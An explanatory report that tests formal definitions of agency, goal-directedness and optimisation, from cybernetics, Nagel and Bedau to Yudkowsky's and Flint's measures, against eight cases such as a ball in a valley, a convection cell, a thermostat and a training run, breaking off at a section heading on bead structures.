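# Agency, goal-directedness and optimisation: do formal definitions separate optimisers from dissipative structures?

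## The question, the terms and eight test systems

Loosely, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour depends on whether it brings about some outcome, and an optimiser is a part or process that pushes things towards outcomes that score well on some measure. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists all use these terms, and several have tried to define them exactly. This is difficult because many very different systems reliably reach particular states. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, and a thin layer of fluid on a hot plate settles into a regular pattern of circulating currents. A bacterium ends up near sugar, and a neural network in training ends up with a low error. Most people would say that the bacterium has a goal, would hesitate over the network, and would find it odd to say so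 of the fluid.

The intuition is strong, but its basis is hard to state. *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball, 2023) describes a film that the biologist David Rogers made through a microscope in the late 1950s. An immune cell follows a zigzagging bacterium among red blood cells and engulfs it. The cell is presumably following a chemical trail, but it is nearly impossible not to see a predator and its prey. Ball also imagines dropping a cannonball and a pigeon from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws predict the cannonball's whole path. The pigeon also obeys the laws of physics, but predicting its path requires assuming that it does not want to hit the ground.

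López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, find no consensus on the point at which a merely self-organising or goal-directed system becomes an agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agency as persistent, goal-directed computation in an environment that is not fully specified. This definition works for engineers, but it takes the meaning of "goal-directed" for granted, and defining that term is the harder half of the problem. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in artificial intelligence count thermostats as agents, but adopts a richer notion that fits human decision-making.

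### States, attractors, policies and utilities

The state of a system is the list of quantities that determines what happens next, given the rule of change. For a ball in a valley, these are position and velocity. Position alone is not enough, because a ball at the lowest point may be at rest or moving. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time by a rule that depends on its current state. An attractor is a state, or set of states, into which the system settles from many starting points. The ball's attractor is rest at the bottom. The basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to the attractor, which for the ball includes every gentle release inside the rim. The Santa Fe Institute's *basin of attraction* entry compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point.

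Suppose the ball sits in thick syrup and its distance from the bottom halves each second, from 8 centimetres to 4, then 2, then 1. Now take the smallest possible training run, a network with a single adjustable number, or weight, *w*, and an error of (*w* − 3)². Gradient descent moves the weight a little way down the slope of the error at each step. With a step size of 0.25, the weight goes from 0 to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, so its distance from 3 also halves each time. The ball and the training run are identical as dynamical systems, so whatever separates them must lie outside the equation they share.

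A more careful definition of an attractor does not help. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, remarked that mathematicians had not agreed on one and proposed his own. Follow the path from a starting point *x* for ever, and let ω(*x*) be the set of points that the path keeps coming arbitrarily close to. A closed set *A* is an attractor if it meets two conditions:

1. The starting points whose ω(*x*) lies inside *A* have positive measure, so that a start picked at random has some chance of ending up in *A*.
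2. No strictly smaller closed set inside *A* draws the same starting points, give or take a set of measure zero.

Under this definition, every smooth dynamical system on a compact space has at least one attractor, so having an attractor cannot show that a system has a goal. Narrower definitions exclude some systems, but for reasons unrelated to goals. MathWorld's *Attractor* entry states that conservative systems, which lose no energy, have no attractors. A frictionless ball, for example, swings from side to side for ever. Friction would bring it to rest, but would not give it an aim. Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system builds on the idea of an attractor, adding that the system must get from a broad basin into a small target set despite disturbances.

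Two more terms, policy and utility function, come from decision theory and artificial intelligence. A policy is the rule that maps a system's inputs to its actions. A thermostat's policy might be to turn the heating on below 19 °C, turn it off above 21 °C and change nothing in between. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system is supposed to favour. The thermostat's could be minus the square of the distance from 20 °C, which scores 20 °C at 0, 19 °C at −1 and 17 °C at −9. But if the ball's utility function is minus its height, the ball "maximises utility" whenever it rolls downhill. Being able to write down a utility function for a thing is therefore very weak evidence that the thing has a goal.

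### Patterns that last only while something flows

The fluid on the hot plate belongs to a class of its own. A dissipative structure is an ordered pattern that exists only while energy or matter flows through it; flames and hurricanes are familiar cases. Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020), in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, start from a balance sheet for entropy, the quantity that the second law of thermodynamics forbids to fall in an isolated system:

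dS = d_iS + d_eS

Here dS is the change in the system's entropy over a short time. Irreversible processes inside the system, such as friction, the spread of heat or chemical reactions, produce the entropy d_iS, which is never negative. The term d_eS is the entropy that crosses the boundary with energy and matter, and it can have either sign. In a steady pattern the system's entropy stays constant, so dS = 0 and d_eS = −d_iS, which means the pattern has to export entropy as fast as it produces it. If the export stops, the entropy inside rises and the pattern disappears.

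Suppose 10 watts of heat enter a fluid layer through a bottom plate at 303 kelvin (30 °C) and leave through a top plate at 293 kelvin. A flow of heat carries entropy equal to the heat divided by the temperature, so 10/303, or 0.0330 watts per kelvin, comes in and 10/293, or 0.0341 watts per kelvin, goes out. The difference of about 0.0011 watts per kelvin is the layer's entropy production. Kondepudi and colleagues give the general rule, which is to multiply each flow by the thermodynamic force that drives it and add up the products. Here the flow is 10 watts and the force is the difference between 1/293 and 1/303, so the product is again about 0.0011 watts per kelvin.

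Nothing in that calculation mentions a pattern. A motionless layer that merely conducts heat exports entropy too. For a pattern to appear, the resting state has to become unstable, and in a fluid layer it does so in the following way. Fluid near the hot plate expands and becomes lighter than the fluid above it. A parcel that happens to drift upwards meets ever colder surroundings, so buoyancy keeps pushing it up. Viscosity slows the parcel down, and heat leaks out of it. The Rayleigh number sets the drive against the damping:

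Ra = α g ΔT h³ / (κ ν)

In the numerator, α is how much the fluid expands per degree, g is gravity, ΔT is the temperature difference between the plates and h is the depth of the layer. In the denominator, κ measures how fast heat spreads and ν is the viscosity. Manneville's *Rayleigh–Bénard convection, thirty years of experimental, theoretical, and modeling work* gives the threshold between two rigid plates as about 1,708. It drops to 657.5 if the fluid slides freely along both plates, and to about 1,101 with a rigid bottom and a free top. A 5-millimetre layer of room-temperature water between rigid plates that differ by one degree has a Rayleigh number of roughly 1,770 and should just begin to turn over, while at half a degree it stays still.

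Guo and Han (2009), in *Critical Rayleigh number in Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, proved for rigid boundaries that the motionless state is stable below the critical Rayleigh number and unstable above it. Above it, a small chance current grows and carries more of the heat upwards. This weakens the temperature contrast that drives the current, while friction inside the fluid increases. The growth levels off and leaves steady rolls, each about as wide as the layer is deep. (Manneville explains that surface tension drove the famous convection hexagons that Henri Bénard photographed around 1900.) In the terms defined above, the resting state has given way to a new attractor. *Rayleigh-Benard Convection* establishes this for all physically reasonable boundary conditions.

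Convection cells also have some of the traits that people associate with purpose. Kondepudi and colleagues point out that a dissipative structure re-forms after a disturbance, which they call self-healing. The fluid also appears to move towards a minimum. *Thermodynamic selection of stationary Rayleigh-Bénard flow states with slip and no-slip boundaries* (2025) identifies a quantity, computed from the state of the fluid, that fell in simulations of a heated gas as convection set in. It was lowest for a single roll, the most stable pattern, and higher for a double roll. If moving downhill on some function is enough to make a system an optimiser, then both a convection cell and a training run qualify.

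### Three ways of settling

Writers in this debate often conflate three kinds of settling. The first is relaxation to equilibrium, as with the ball. Bickhard, in *The Interactivist Model*, calls the result an energy-well stability, because the ball would stay where it is indefinitely if it were sealed off from the rest of the world. Kondepudi and colleagues describe thermodynamics as "end-directed" because the classical theory fixes a system's final state but not the path to it. They also argue that this end-directedness gives rise to organism-like behaviour in systems out of equilibrium, but for the ball it means only coming to rest.

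A pattern that a flow maintains behaves in the opposite way. If a convection cell is sealed off, its temperatures even out, its currents stop and the cell disappears. The difference between a steady state and equilibrium can be stated mathematically. A chapter of a Caltech thesis, *Life is widely—and plastically—dissipative*, describes a system that hops at random between a number of states. When the system is steady, it enters each state as often as it leaves it. Equilibrium also requires hops between every pair of states to be equally frequent in both directions. A system that only hops from A to B to C and back to A can be steady, but it is not at equilibrium because none of its hops is matched by one in reverse. Fluid in a convection roll moves in such a loop, up one side and down the other.

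A computer training a neural network draws current and gives off heat, so its hardware is far from equilibrium. But the network's weights settle according to a rule that a programmer chose. The same program reaches the same weights on a chip that wastes half as much power, whereas halving the heat flow through a fluid layer may prevent convection rolls from forming. Kondepudi and colleagues say that a machine's entropy production measures its inefficiency, while in a dissipative structure entropy production maintains the structure. They add that a machine's organisation comes from a designer, while that of a dissipative structure arises spontaneously. Cutting the power stops the computation, just as cutting the heat flow stops a convection cell, but the trained weights stay on the disk, like the ball in its valley.

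Kondepudi and colleagues class living systems as a subset of dissipative structures. An animal cut off from food and air breaks down, just as a convection cell does when its heating stops. A mouse is both a dissipative structure and a goal-seeker, so the question is what, if anything, some dissipative structures have that others lack.

The amount of energy a system dissipates cannot separate optimisers from other dissipative structures. According to the thesis chapter, the power living cells use per unit of volume varies by more than seven orders of magnitude, and microbes in ocean sediments use less than a millionth as much as fast-growing *E. coli*. Any cut-off low enough to include the sediment microbes also includes a burning candle and a graphics processor. Ball distinguishes biological agents by their behaviour instead. He writes that convection patterns in the ocean and atmosphere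 sustain order and dissipate energy, but that only biological agents seem capable of open-ended, improvised behaviour governed by goals. He may well be right, but he does not explain what this difference consists of.

### Eight test systems

This report tests the definitions on the same eight cases. The ball in a valley and the convection cell are the two simple physical ones. The candle flame is harder because it helps keep itself burning. Bickhard observes that it stays above the temperature of combustion, melts and vaporises its own wax, and creates the air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste. But the flame can only burn, so it has no alternative to switch to when the wax runs low.

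A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. In an ordinary room, it will keep the temperature at 20 °C despite open windows and cold nights. A person chooses the set point. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, use the thermostat as their example of a system that is an agent under some accounts but that most people would not call one.

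The bacterium, an example Bickhard takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, is a single cell with no nervous system. It keeps swimming when it is heading up a sugar gradient and tumbles into a new direction when it is heading down. The mouse, which has goals if anything nonhuman does, has a nervous system. It looks for food, remembers where it found some, and takes another route when something blocks the usual one.

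The last two cases come from machine learning and are easy to confuse. A training run is the process that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on examples. The result is a trained network with fixed weights, a rule that turns inputs into outputs and no longer changes. Kagan and colleagues sort systems into those that react without memory, those that have memory but follow a fixed rule, and those whose rule changes with their own past activity. They hold that only the last kind can have agency. By that criterion, the training run is at least a candidate and the trained network, taken alone, is not, even though the trained network is what plays chess or answers questions. The scheme is hard to apply even to simple devices. Kagan and colleagues list the classical on/off thermostat as memoryless but the "bang-bang" thermostat, which is also an on/off device, as having memory.

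### What a principled difference has to do

A definition that draws a real distinction among these eight cases must meet three requirements. First, it must sort the clear cases correctly, with the mouse on one side and the ball and the convection cell on the other. The other five are disputable, and a good definition may overturn common opinion about them. This requirement already rules out the simplest proposal, which is to test for persistence and return to an attractor. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that this test is too permissive, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all pass it.

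The verdict must also not depend on an arbitrary choice of variables. Some choice is unavoidable, since even "temperature" lumps together the motions of countless molecules, but two equally good descriptions of one system should not give opposite answers. Suppose one engineer draws the boundary around the thermostat alone and finds no goal, only a switch that reacts to a strip of metal. Another includes the boiler and the room and finds a system whose goal is to keep the room at 20 °C. If nothing favours either boundary, the goal belongs to the description rather than the system. Kagan and colleagues object on these grounds to theories that tie agency to an observer's frame of reference, because agency could then no longer be an objective feature of a system. Defenders of such theories can accept this consequence, but they must then explain why the mouse seems so much less open to redescription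 than the ball.

Finally, the definition must explain why the cases differ. "Consists of living cells" fails this requirement. It classifies the mouse, the ball and the convection cell correctly under any change of variables, but it doesn't explain what being alive has to do with having goals, and it excludes every machine by fiat. López-Díaz and Gershenson make a similar criticism of theories that treat agency as a basic property of life. Unless such theories explain how agency could emerge gradually from simpler matter, they risk a merely descriptive vitalism, which labels the difference between a bacterium and a flame without explaining it.

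## Optimisation as reliable convergence on a small set of outcomes

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, to this project. The essay became central to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. It defines purpose using only what an observer records going into and coming out of an object, ignoring the object's internal structure.

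The definition narrows in steps. Behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. It is active if the thing supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone or a bird soaring on a rising current. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if it is also controlled by negative feedback, meaning that the thing corrects its behaviour according to its remaining distance from the goal. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo meets all these conditions. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful because its movement has no final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a snake's strike at a frog as behaviour without feedback,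 because the strike may be too fast for the snake to correct it by sight.

They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. The energy step is more exact, and it mostly determines how the test systems are classified. It excludes the convection cell, since the hot plate drives the fluid directly, and probably the ball, whose energy comes from its height in the Earth's gravity. A candle flame burns its own wax and so counts as active. But the energy step also excludes a vulture soaring in search of carrion, and the thermostat's classification again depends on where the boundary is drawn. The wall switch alone is passive because it supplies no energy, but the switch and boiler together are active.

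### Persistence, plasticity and the pendulum

Later writers dropped the energy step and kept the idea of correcting errors. According to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Gerd Sommerhoff wanted a single account of goal-directedness for people, for organisms that cannot form intentions and for inanimate systems. The philosopher Ernest Nagel shared that aim and picked out two marks of a goal-directed system. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines them in roughly this way:

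- **Plasticity:** the system reaches the same outcome from different starting positions or along different causal paths.
- **Persistence:** when disturbances within some range threaten the outcome, the system makes compensating changes that keep it on course.

Nagel's example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. When the level rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the level returns to normal.

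Neither definition mentions intentions or a nervous system, and a damped pendulum satisfies both. It comes to rest at the bottom of its arc from any starting angle and returns there after a gust of wind, much like a marble in a bowl. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel saw that if such things counted as goal-directed, almost every process would, and the concept would be superfluous.

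He therefore added a condition that Okasha traces to Sommerhoff. The variables that govern the system must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. Bedau tests several readings of this condition on pendulums. If the system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum qualifies when its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which react to the blood and not to each other. Requiring the restoring force to be independent of the disturbance excludes every working regulator, because regulators work by matching the force to the disturbance. Requiring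 a longer causal chain doesn't help either, because a pendulum would still qualify if the temperature of its rubber band depended on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Nagel's final version allows the two forces to match as long as the system itself makes them match. His example is the Watt governor, whose weighted arms swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the steam supply. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the dependence comes from the linkage and not from a law of nature alone. Bedau answers that a bowl is also a structure, and that nothing brings a marble back once the bowl is broken. This defeats Nagel's wording, but the two systems still differ, because a mechanic can adjust the linkage so that the same engine settles at another speed, whereas the marble can only settle at the lowest point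 of its bowl.

Nagel was not certain that the distinction between goal-directed systems and others is objective. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) quotes a 1961 passage in which he recalled that people before Newton thought of falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and left open whether the modern classification has a firmer basis.

Bedau concludes that no condition on a system's dynamics will solve the problem, because what the marble lacks is value. Suppose an animal had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance. The marble would obey the same equation, but its movements would now benefit a creature with interests of its own and contribute to that creature's goals. Bedau applies the same idea to a dissipative structure, the vortex in a draining bathtub. The vortex and a plant both need a continual supply of water,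 but most people would agree with him that the water is good only for the plant. Bedau acknowledges that explaining why plants have interests and inanimate things do not would take a theory of value, so his appeal to value leaves the difference unexplained.

Definitions based on success are also hard to apply when a system fails to reach its goal. Tugby discusses a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat never reaches its goal, and its crouching fits equally well with the hypothesis that it is after a bird. The obvious fix is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. Tugby argues that the straightforward versions of this fix either face counterexamples or become vacuous, and considers treating goal-directedness as a real power of the system, irreducible to patterns of behaviour.

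The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock keep Nagel's two marks. In *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), persistence is the tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that trajectory from various starting points. They hold that both arise because a small thing moves inside a larger field that guides it. Dung beetles, for example, use the polarised light of the sky to walk straight away from a dung pile. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the light, the beetles could no longer find their way. Babcock and McShea also accept a consequence that Nagel tried to avoid, which is that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, though only minimally, since gravity guides it to the bottom.

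Babcock and McShea instead draw the line at agency, which requires the guiding field to lie inside the system. A swimmer carried away from the shore by a rip current is not acting as an agent, but one who swims out to escape noisy children is, because their own brain states guide them. This excludes the rock, which controls no part of itself, while *E. coli* controls its flagellum. The convection cell is harder to exclude. Each parcel of fluid sits inside a larger circulation that carries it round, and both lie inside the layer, so the account, read literally, implies that the layer directs itself. Babcock and McShea treat agency as a matter of how many levels are nested inside a system and how deeply, so they could place the layer near the bottom of the scale but could not easily exclude it.

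### Counting improbable outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed looking at the result instead of the behaviour that led to it. An optimisation process puts some part of the world into a state that ranks high in an agent's preferences and would be unlikely to arise spontaneously. To measure how far the process has gone, rank the possible outcomes, find the fraction that are at least as good as the actual one, and take the logarithm:

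bits of optimisation = −log₂(fraction of outcomes at least as good)

If outcomes are not equally likely, the total probability of those at least as good as the one achieved replaces the fraction. Suppose someone tosses three coins and wants as many heads as possible. Three heads is the best of eight equally likely outcomes, so it scores 3 bits. Four of the eight contain two or more heads, so exactly two heads scores 1 bit. One head scores 0.19 bits, and none scores 0. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that would have been as good or better.

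If we divide a valley into 1,024 equally likely cells and rank them by depth, a ball that ends in the lowest cell scores −log₂(1/1,024), or 10 bits. If we divide a room's possible temperatures into 1,024 equally likely bins and rank them by distance from the set point, a thermostat that keeps the room in the closest bin gets the same score.

The score also depends on what the observer expected. Alex Altair, who has developed Yudkowsky's measure further, imagines dropping probes on a planet hidden by fog and finding that they roll far from their landing spots and gather in a few places. This would surprise an observer who expected the probes to stay roughly where they landed, but not one who had a map of the craters. If, according to the map, the ball has a one-in-two chance of ending in the lowest cell, its score falls from 10 bits to 1. One could try to exclude the ball by including gravity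 in the background expectation, but including how the boiler and switch work would lower the thermostat's score in the same way.

Yudkowsky's ranking comes from an agent's preferences, so his measure presupposes the agent that a definition is meant to identify. Altair allows any ranking of states. That makes the measure more general, but an observer can then rank whatever happened above everything else and count it as strong optimisation. *Defining optimization*, a page from a research wiki on the subject, lists this among the difficult cases that a good definition must clarify, and notes that no formal definition is yet accepted.

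Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, raised a simpler difficulty, which is that a bottle cap can score highly just by staying in place. Suppose a bottle takes up 1/1,024 of a sealed room and holds 100 water molecules. If each molecule could otherwise be anywhere in the room, a cap that keeps them all inside scores 1,000 bits, a hundred times the thermostat's score.

### Flint's definition

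Alex Flint's answer was to look for robustness instead of improbability, and to stop separating the thing that optimises from the thing it acts on. Builders, bricks and building site form one physical system, and the question is how that whole system changes. It is an optimising system if it meets these conditions:

1. There is a target set of configurations, which is smaller than a surrounding set, the basin of attraction.
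2. From any configuration in the basin, the system tends to evolve towards the target set.
3. It continues to tend towards the same target set despite perturbations along at least some dimensions.

If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back in the morning, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint. Strictly, the third condition adds little to the second, because a perturbation that leaves the system inside its basin only moves it to another starting point from which it already tends towards the target.

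Flint compares optimising systems in three ways. *Robustness* is how many dimensions one can disturb the system along, and how far, without changing where it is heading. A self-driving car may cope with being moved to another part of the road, but not with changes to critical bits of its code. *Duality* is the extent to which the system divides into a part that optimises and a part being optimised, as with a robot and the vase it is moving. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target without making it less robust.

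A ball in a valley meets the definition weakly, because it recovers from a push but a barrier will stop it. Adding an intelligent robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system much more robust. Flint treats the difference as one of degree. A tree also qualifies, although it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and can regrow from a stump. A computer running gradient descent is an optimising system too. According to Flint, a fixed network that identifies faces is not, so the test case of the trained network taken alone does not meet the definition.

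Flint excludes the billiard table because moving one ball while the others are still moving changes where they all come to rest. This is hard to reconcile with including the tree. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape, and Flint allows for this by putting many shapes into the target set. The billiard table's target set could likewise contain every arrangement in which all the balls are at rest. Friction brings the balls to rest from any starting state, however often someone interferes. The table is excluded only if the target has to specify the balls' positions, which the definition does not require.

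Flint denies that a satellite in orbit is an optimising system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one. But when he later links his definition to dynamical systems theory, he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle whose states all belong to the target set. The first claim is right for an ideal satellite. A limit cycle is an isolated loop, and a stable one draws in nearby paths, whereas an ideal satellite could follow any of the orbits near its own for ever. A pendulum clock is a better example of a limit cycle, since it returns to its regular swing after a small nudge. The clock is therefore an optimising system by Flint's definition, although Rosenblueth and colleagues had used clocks to show that orderly behaviour need not be purposeful.

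For the bottle cap, Flint takes the basin to be the configurations with all the water inside. The target set is then the same as the basin, when the definition requires it to be smaller. His other reason, that nothing brings back a molecule that is outside a capped bottle, holds even if he chose the basin to get this answer. A bottle whose cap let molecules in but not out would slowly collect the water in the room and would meet the definition. The universe fails, or at best qualifies very weakly, because nearly all its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy, so its target set would contain almost the whole basin.

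### A bead and a program

The match between the ball in syrup and the one-weight training run did not depend on choosing convenient numbers. Consider a bead on a wire in a liquid so thick that inertia doesn't matter. If *x* is its position, *V*(*x*) its potential energy and γ the strength of the friction, it moves according to

γ dx/dt = −V′(x)

The slope *V*′ pushes the bead downhill, and friction sets its speed. To follow the bead on a computer, one takes short time steps of length Δt and moves it by −(Δt/γ)V′(x) each time. Gradient descent on an error function *f* uses the rule

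x_new = x − η f′(x)

where η is the step size. If *f* is the same function as *V* and η equals Δt/γ, the two rules are identical.

Flint's example is a program that finds the square root of two by minimising f(x) = (x² − 2)², whose slope is 4x(x² − 2). At x = 1 the slope is −4, so a step size of 0.05 moves the estimate up by 0.2, to 1.2. The slope there is −2.688, so the next estimate is 1.334. The following three are 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413, approaching 1.414. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the 1.393 with 1.8, the program goes to 1.354, then 1.399, and still converges on the same answer. Flint rightly points out that most computer code cannot recover from such a change, but a bead on a wire bent to the shape of *f* can also recover if it is moved.

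The correspondence breaks down when the steps are large, and the passive bead is then more reliable than the program. A bead released at x = 3 slides down to 1.414. The program, started at 3 with the same step size, overshoots to −1.2 and settles at −1.414, the other minimum. Started at 4, it jumps to −7.2, then to about 65, and never settles. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in a machine that follows a moving light with badly damped feedback and swings ever more widely from side to side.

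Flint insists on taking the configuration of the whole computer, not just the number it is adjusting, as the state of the system. This is sensible, because the number is inert and something else changes it. The whole computer includes a processor, a power supply and code, any of which can fail, but the bead also depends on an intact wire and the liquid around it. The computer can fail in far more ways, but Bedau used pendulums to show that this kind of difference in complexity is insufficient.

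### What to count, and for how long

Several objections to Flint's definition concern how to measure the sizes of the basin and the target set. For example, a metal bar that is hot at one end and cold at the other evolves towards an even temperature, as it would from any other starting distribution that doesn't vaporise it. If someone heats a spot along the way, the heat spreads out again. If a configuration is a temperature profile, the even profile is a tiny target in a huge basin, so the bar is an optimising system under the definition.

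Flint's treatment of the universe suggests a reply, which is to count arrangements of atoms instead of temperature profiles. Nearly all the arrangements compatible with the bar's energy look evenly warm, so the target set is almost the whole basin and the bar does not qualify. But this way of counting excludes the ball too. When a 10-gram ball rolls down through a height of 10 centimetres and stops, about 0.01 joules become heat. At room temperature, this raises the entropy of the ball and valley by about 3 × 10¹⁸ bits, far more than the 10 bits removed by narrowing the ball's position to one cell. Entropy does not fall in a closed system, so by this count no closed system ever moves from a large set of configurations into a much smaller one, even if it is a sealed box with a mushroom growing inside.

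Flint offers two refinements for a related problem, that any sealed system eventually runs down. The first is to judge the system only up to some finite time, which does not help here because the entropy rises while the ball is still rolling. The second is to assume an outside source of power. If the system can also release heat to its surroundings, it can export entropy, and its own configurations can narrow. The tree and the mouse then qualify, but so does a convection cell, which also has outside power and releases heat. The definition therefore admits dissipative structures along with organisms if one counts every atom, and admits the metal bar if one counts only a few large-scale variables.

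The time limit matters more for another counterexample, a galaxy with a large black hole at its centre. Matter that falls in does not come out, so the galaxy appears to be optimising for a bigger black hole, and moving a few stars will not change that. Over a short period, most stars orbit, as the satellite does, and the galaxy does not qualify as an optimising system. The case for calling it one gets stronger over a very long period, as more stars fall in. A defender could accept the galaxy as a weak optimising system, as Flint accepts the ball, but that classification would still depend on the period chosen.

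An observer can also inflate the basin at will, for example by adding 20 imaginary switches to the ball's state, with the rule that every switch returns to zero at each step. The basin becomes 2²⁰ times larger and the target set stays the same size, so a score of 10 bits becomes 30, although nothing about the ball has changed. Preferring the simplest adequate description would remove these extra dimensions, but observers who begin with different ideas of simplicity could still disagree, and nobody has shown that their disagreement stays within a fixed limit. Flint's demand for a physical configuration space also rules out imaginary switches, but it doesn't rule out a row of 20 real spring-loaded ones, or a computer that scores a million bits by repeatedly resetting a million-bit memory to zero.

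A last objection is that Flint seems to leave out direct methods of optimisation. For example, one can find the minimum of (x² − 2)² without gradual descent, by setting its slope to zero and solving algebraically. Most people would call that optimisation, and the definition of an optimisation problem doesn't mention time. Flint concedes that his term departs from ordinary usage. He is interested in processes that correct errors, and many direct methods don't correct them. If a bit flips during Gaussian elimination, a standard procedure for solving sets of equations, the error carries through to the end, whereas an iterative method drives it back towards zero.

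The reply explains his interest but does not exclude direct solvers from the definition. A direct solver overwrites a memory cell with the answer, whatever number the cell held at the start. The possible starting numbers therefore form a large basin and the answer a small target, at least for disturbances that come before the overwriting. By the same reasoning, any program that always prints the same word is an optimising system, so under this definition there is no important difference between solving a problem and printing a fixed reply.

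Altair accepts cases like the ball. In his view, optimisation is a weaker notion than agency and includes balls that roll into basins. He regards agents as a more complicated kind of optimiser that researchers should tackle once they understand the general case. *Defining optimization* takes the same position on attractors. This position is consistent and makes "optimising system" a useful general term, but it means that optimisation alone cannot separate the bacterium from the convection cell.

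### Changing the target

Of Flint's three measures, retargetability is the best candidate for a dividing line. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different spot, or push a ball to the highest point of a valley instead of the lowest. When a ball rolls on its own, there is generally no microscopic change that would make it roll somewhere else. A tree falls in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once. Flint suggests that retargetability may point towards something like the concept of an agent.

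Flint judges only the ball, gradient descent and the fixed network among the eight test systems. Applying his conditions to the other five gives the following results.

| Test system | Optimising system? | Small change that gives it a new target |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | None in a steep valley |
| Convection cell | Yes, towards steady rolls | A slightly smaller temperature difference, which leaves the fluid still |
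| Candle flame | Yes, while wax and air last | A brief puff, which leaves it out |
| Thermostat with boiler and room | Yes | A turn of the dial |
| Bacterium in a sugar gradient | Yes | A change to the proteins that detect sugar |
| Mouse in its surroundings | Yes | A change in the brain circuits for hunger or thirst |
| Training run | Yes | A reversed sign in the update rule |
| Trained network alone | No | Does not apply |

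The convection cell is an awkward case. With a temperature difference of one degree between its plates, the 5-millimetre layer of water is only just past the threshold for convection. Lowering the difference to 0.95 degrees takes the layer below the threshold, and the water becomes still. Raising it back to one degree brings the rolls back. This change is not strictly microscopic, since it affects a great many molecules in the plates, but turning a thermostat's dial is not microscopic either. Flint gives no figure for how small a change has to be.

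Even a ball in a dish can have an adjustable target. Suppose the dish is 20 centimetres wide and half a millimetre deep, curved like part of a sphere with a radius of 10 metres. The ball settles at the lowest point. Sliding a sheet of paper 0.1 millimetres thick under one edge of the dish moves that point 5 millimetres towards the other side. Each extra sheet moves it by about the same amount, so the number of sheets controls where the ball settles.

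Unlike the dish, the thermostat combines an adjustable target with strong resistance to disturbance. A steady draught that pushes on the ball with one two-thousandth of its weight also moves it 5 millimetres. A steeper dish would resist the draught better, but the paper would then move the ball less, because the same curvature governs both. In the thermostat the two are separate, so a light touch on the dial can move the target by five degrees while the boiler still has kilowatts of heat to hold the room there on a cold night.

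Some passive flows also have both features. Where a river runs above the surrounding plain between banks of its own silt, a narrow cut in one bank can send the water down a new course. The flow then deepens the new channel, which makes it hard to divert again. A small change to the boundary has redirected a large flow onto a stable path. One could exclude the river by also requiring that the system have many possible targets and that an equally small change can reverse the switch. A dial marked in half-degrees from 5 °C to 30 °C offers 51 targets and turns back as easily as it turns forwards, while the river has few possible courses and the fluid layer has only a few patterns.

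A stricter test of this kind would exclude most natural flows, but it would also count against systems that protect their goals. Suppose an engineer stores the robot's target in three separate memories and has the robot follow the majority. Changing any one memory no longer redirects the robot. It still carries the vase to the same place by the same means, and it copes with more faults on the way. It is harder to retarget by Flint's measure, but surely no less goal-directed than it was with one memory.

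## Physical structures that appear to seek energy

A convection cell stays in place on its hot plate. The chemist Dilip Kondepudi, the psychologists James Dixon and Benjamin De Bari, and their colleagues have made structures, some from metal beads and some from floating pellets, that are harder to call passive. Roughly speaking, these structures move towards places with more energy, stay away from places with less and re-form after being broken up. These experiments provide the best argument that no sharp line separates goal-seeking organisms from other dissipative structures.

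### Trees made of beads

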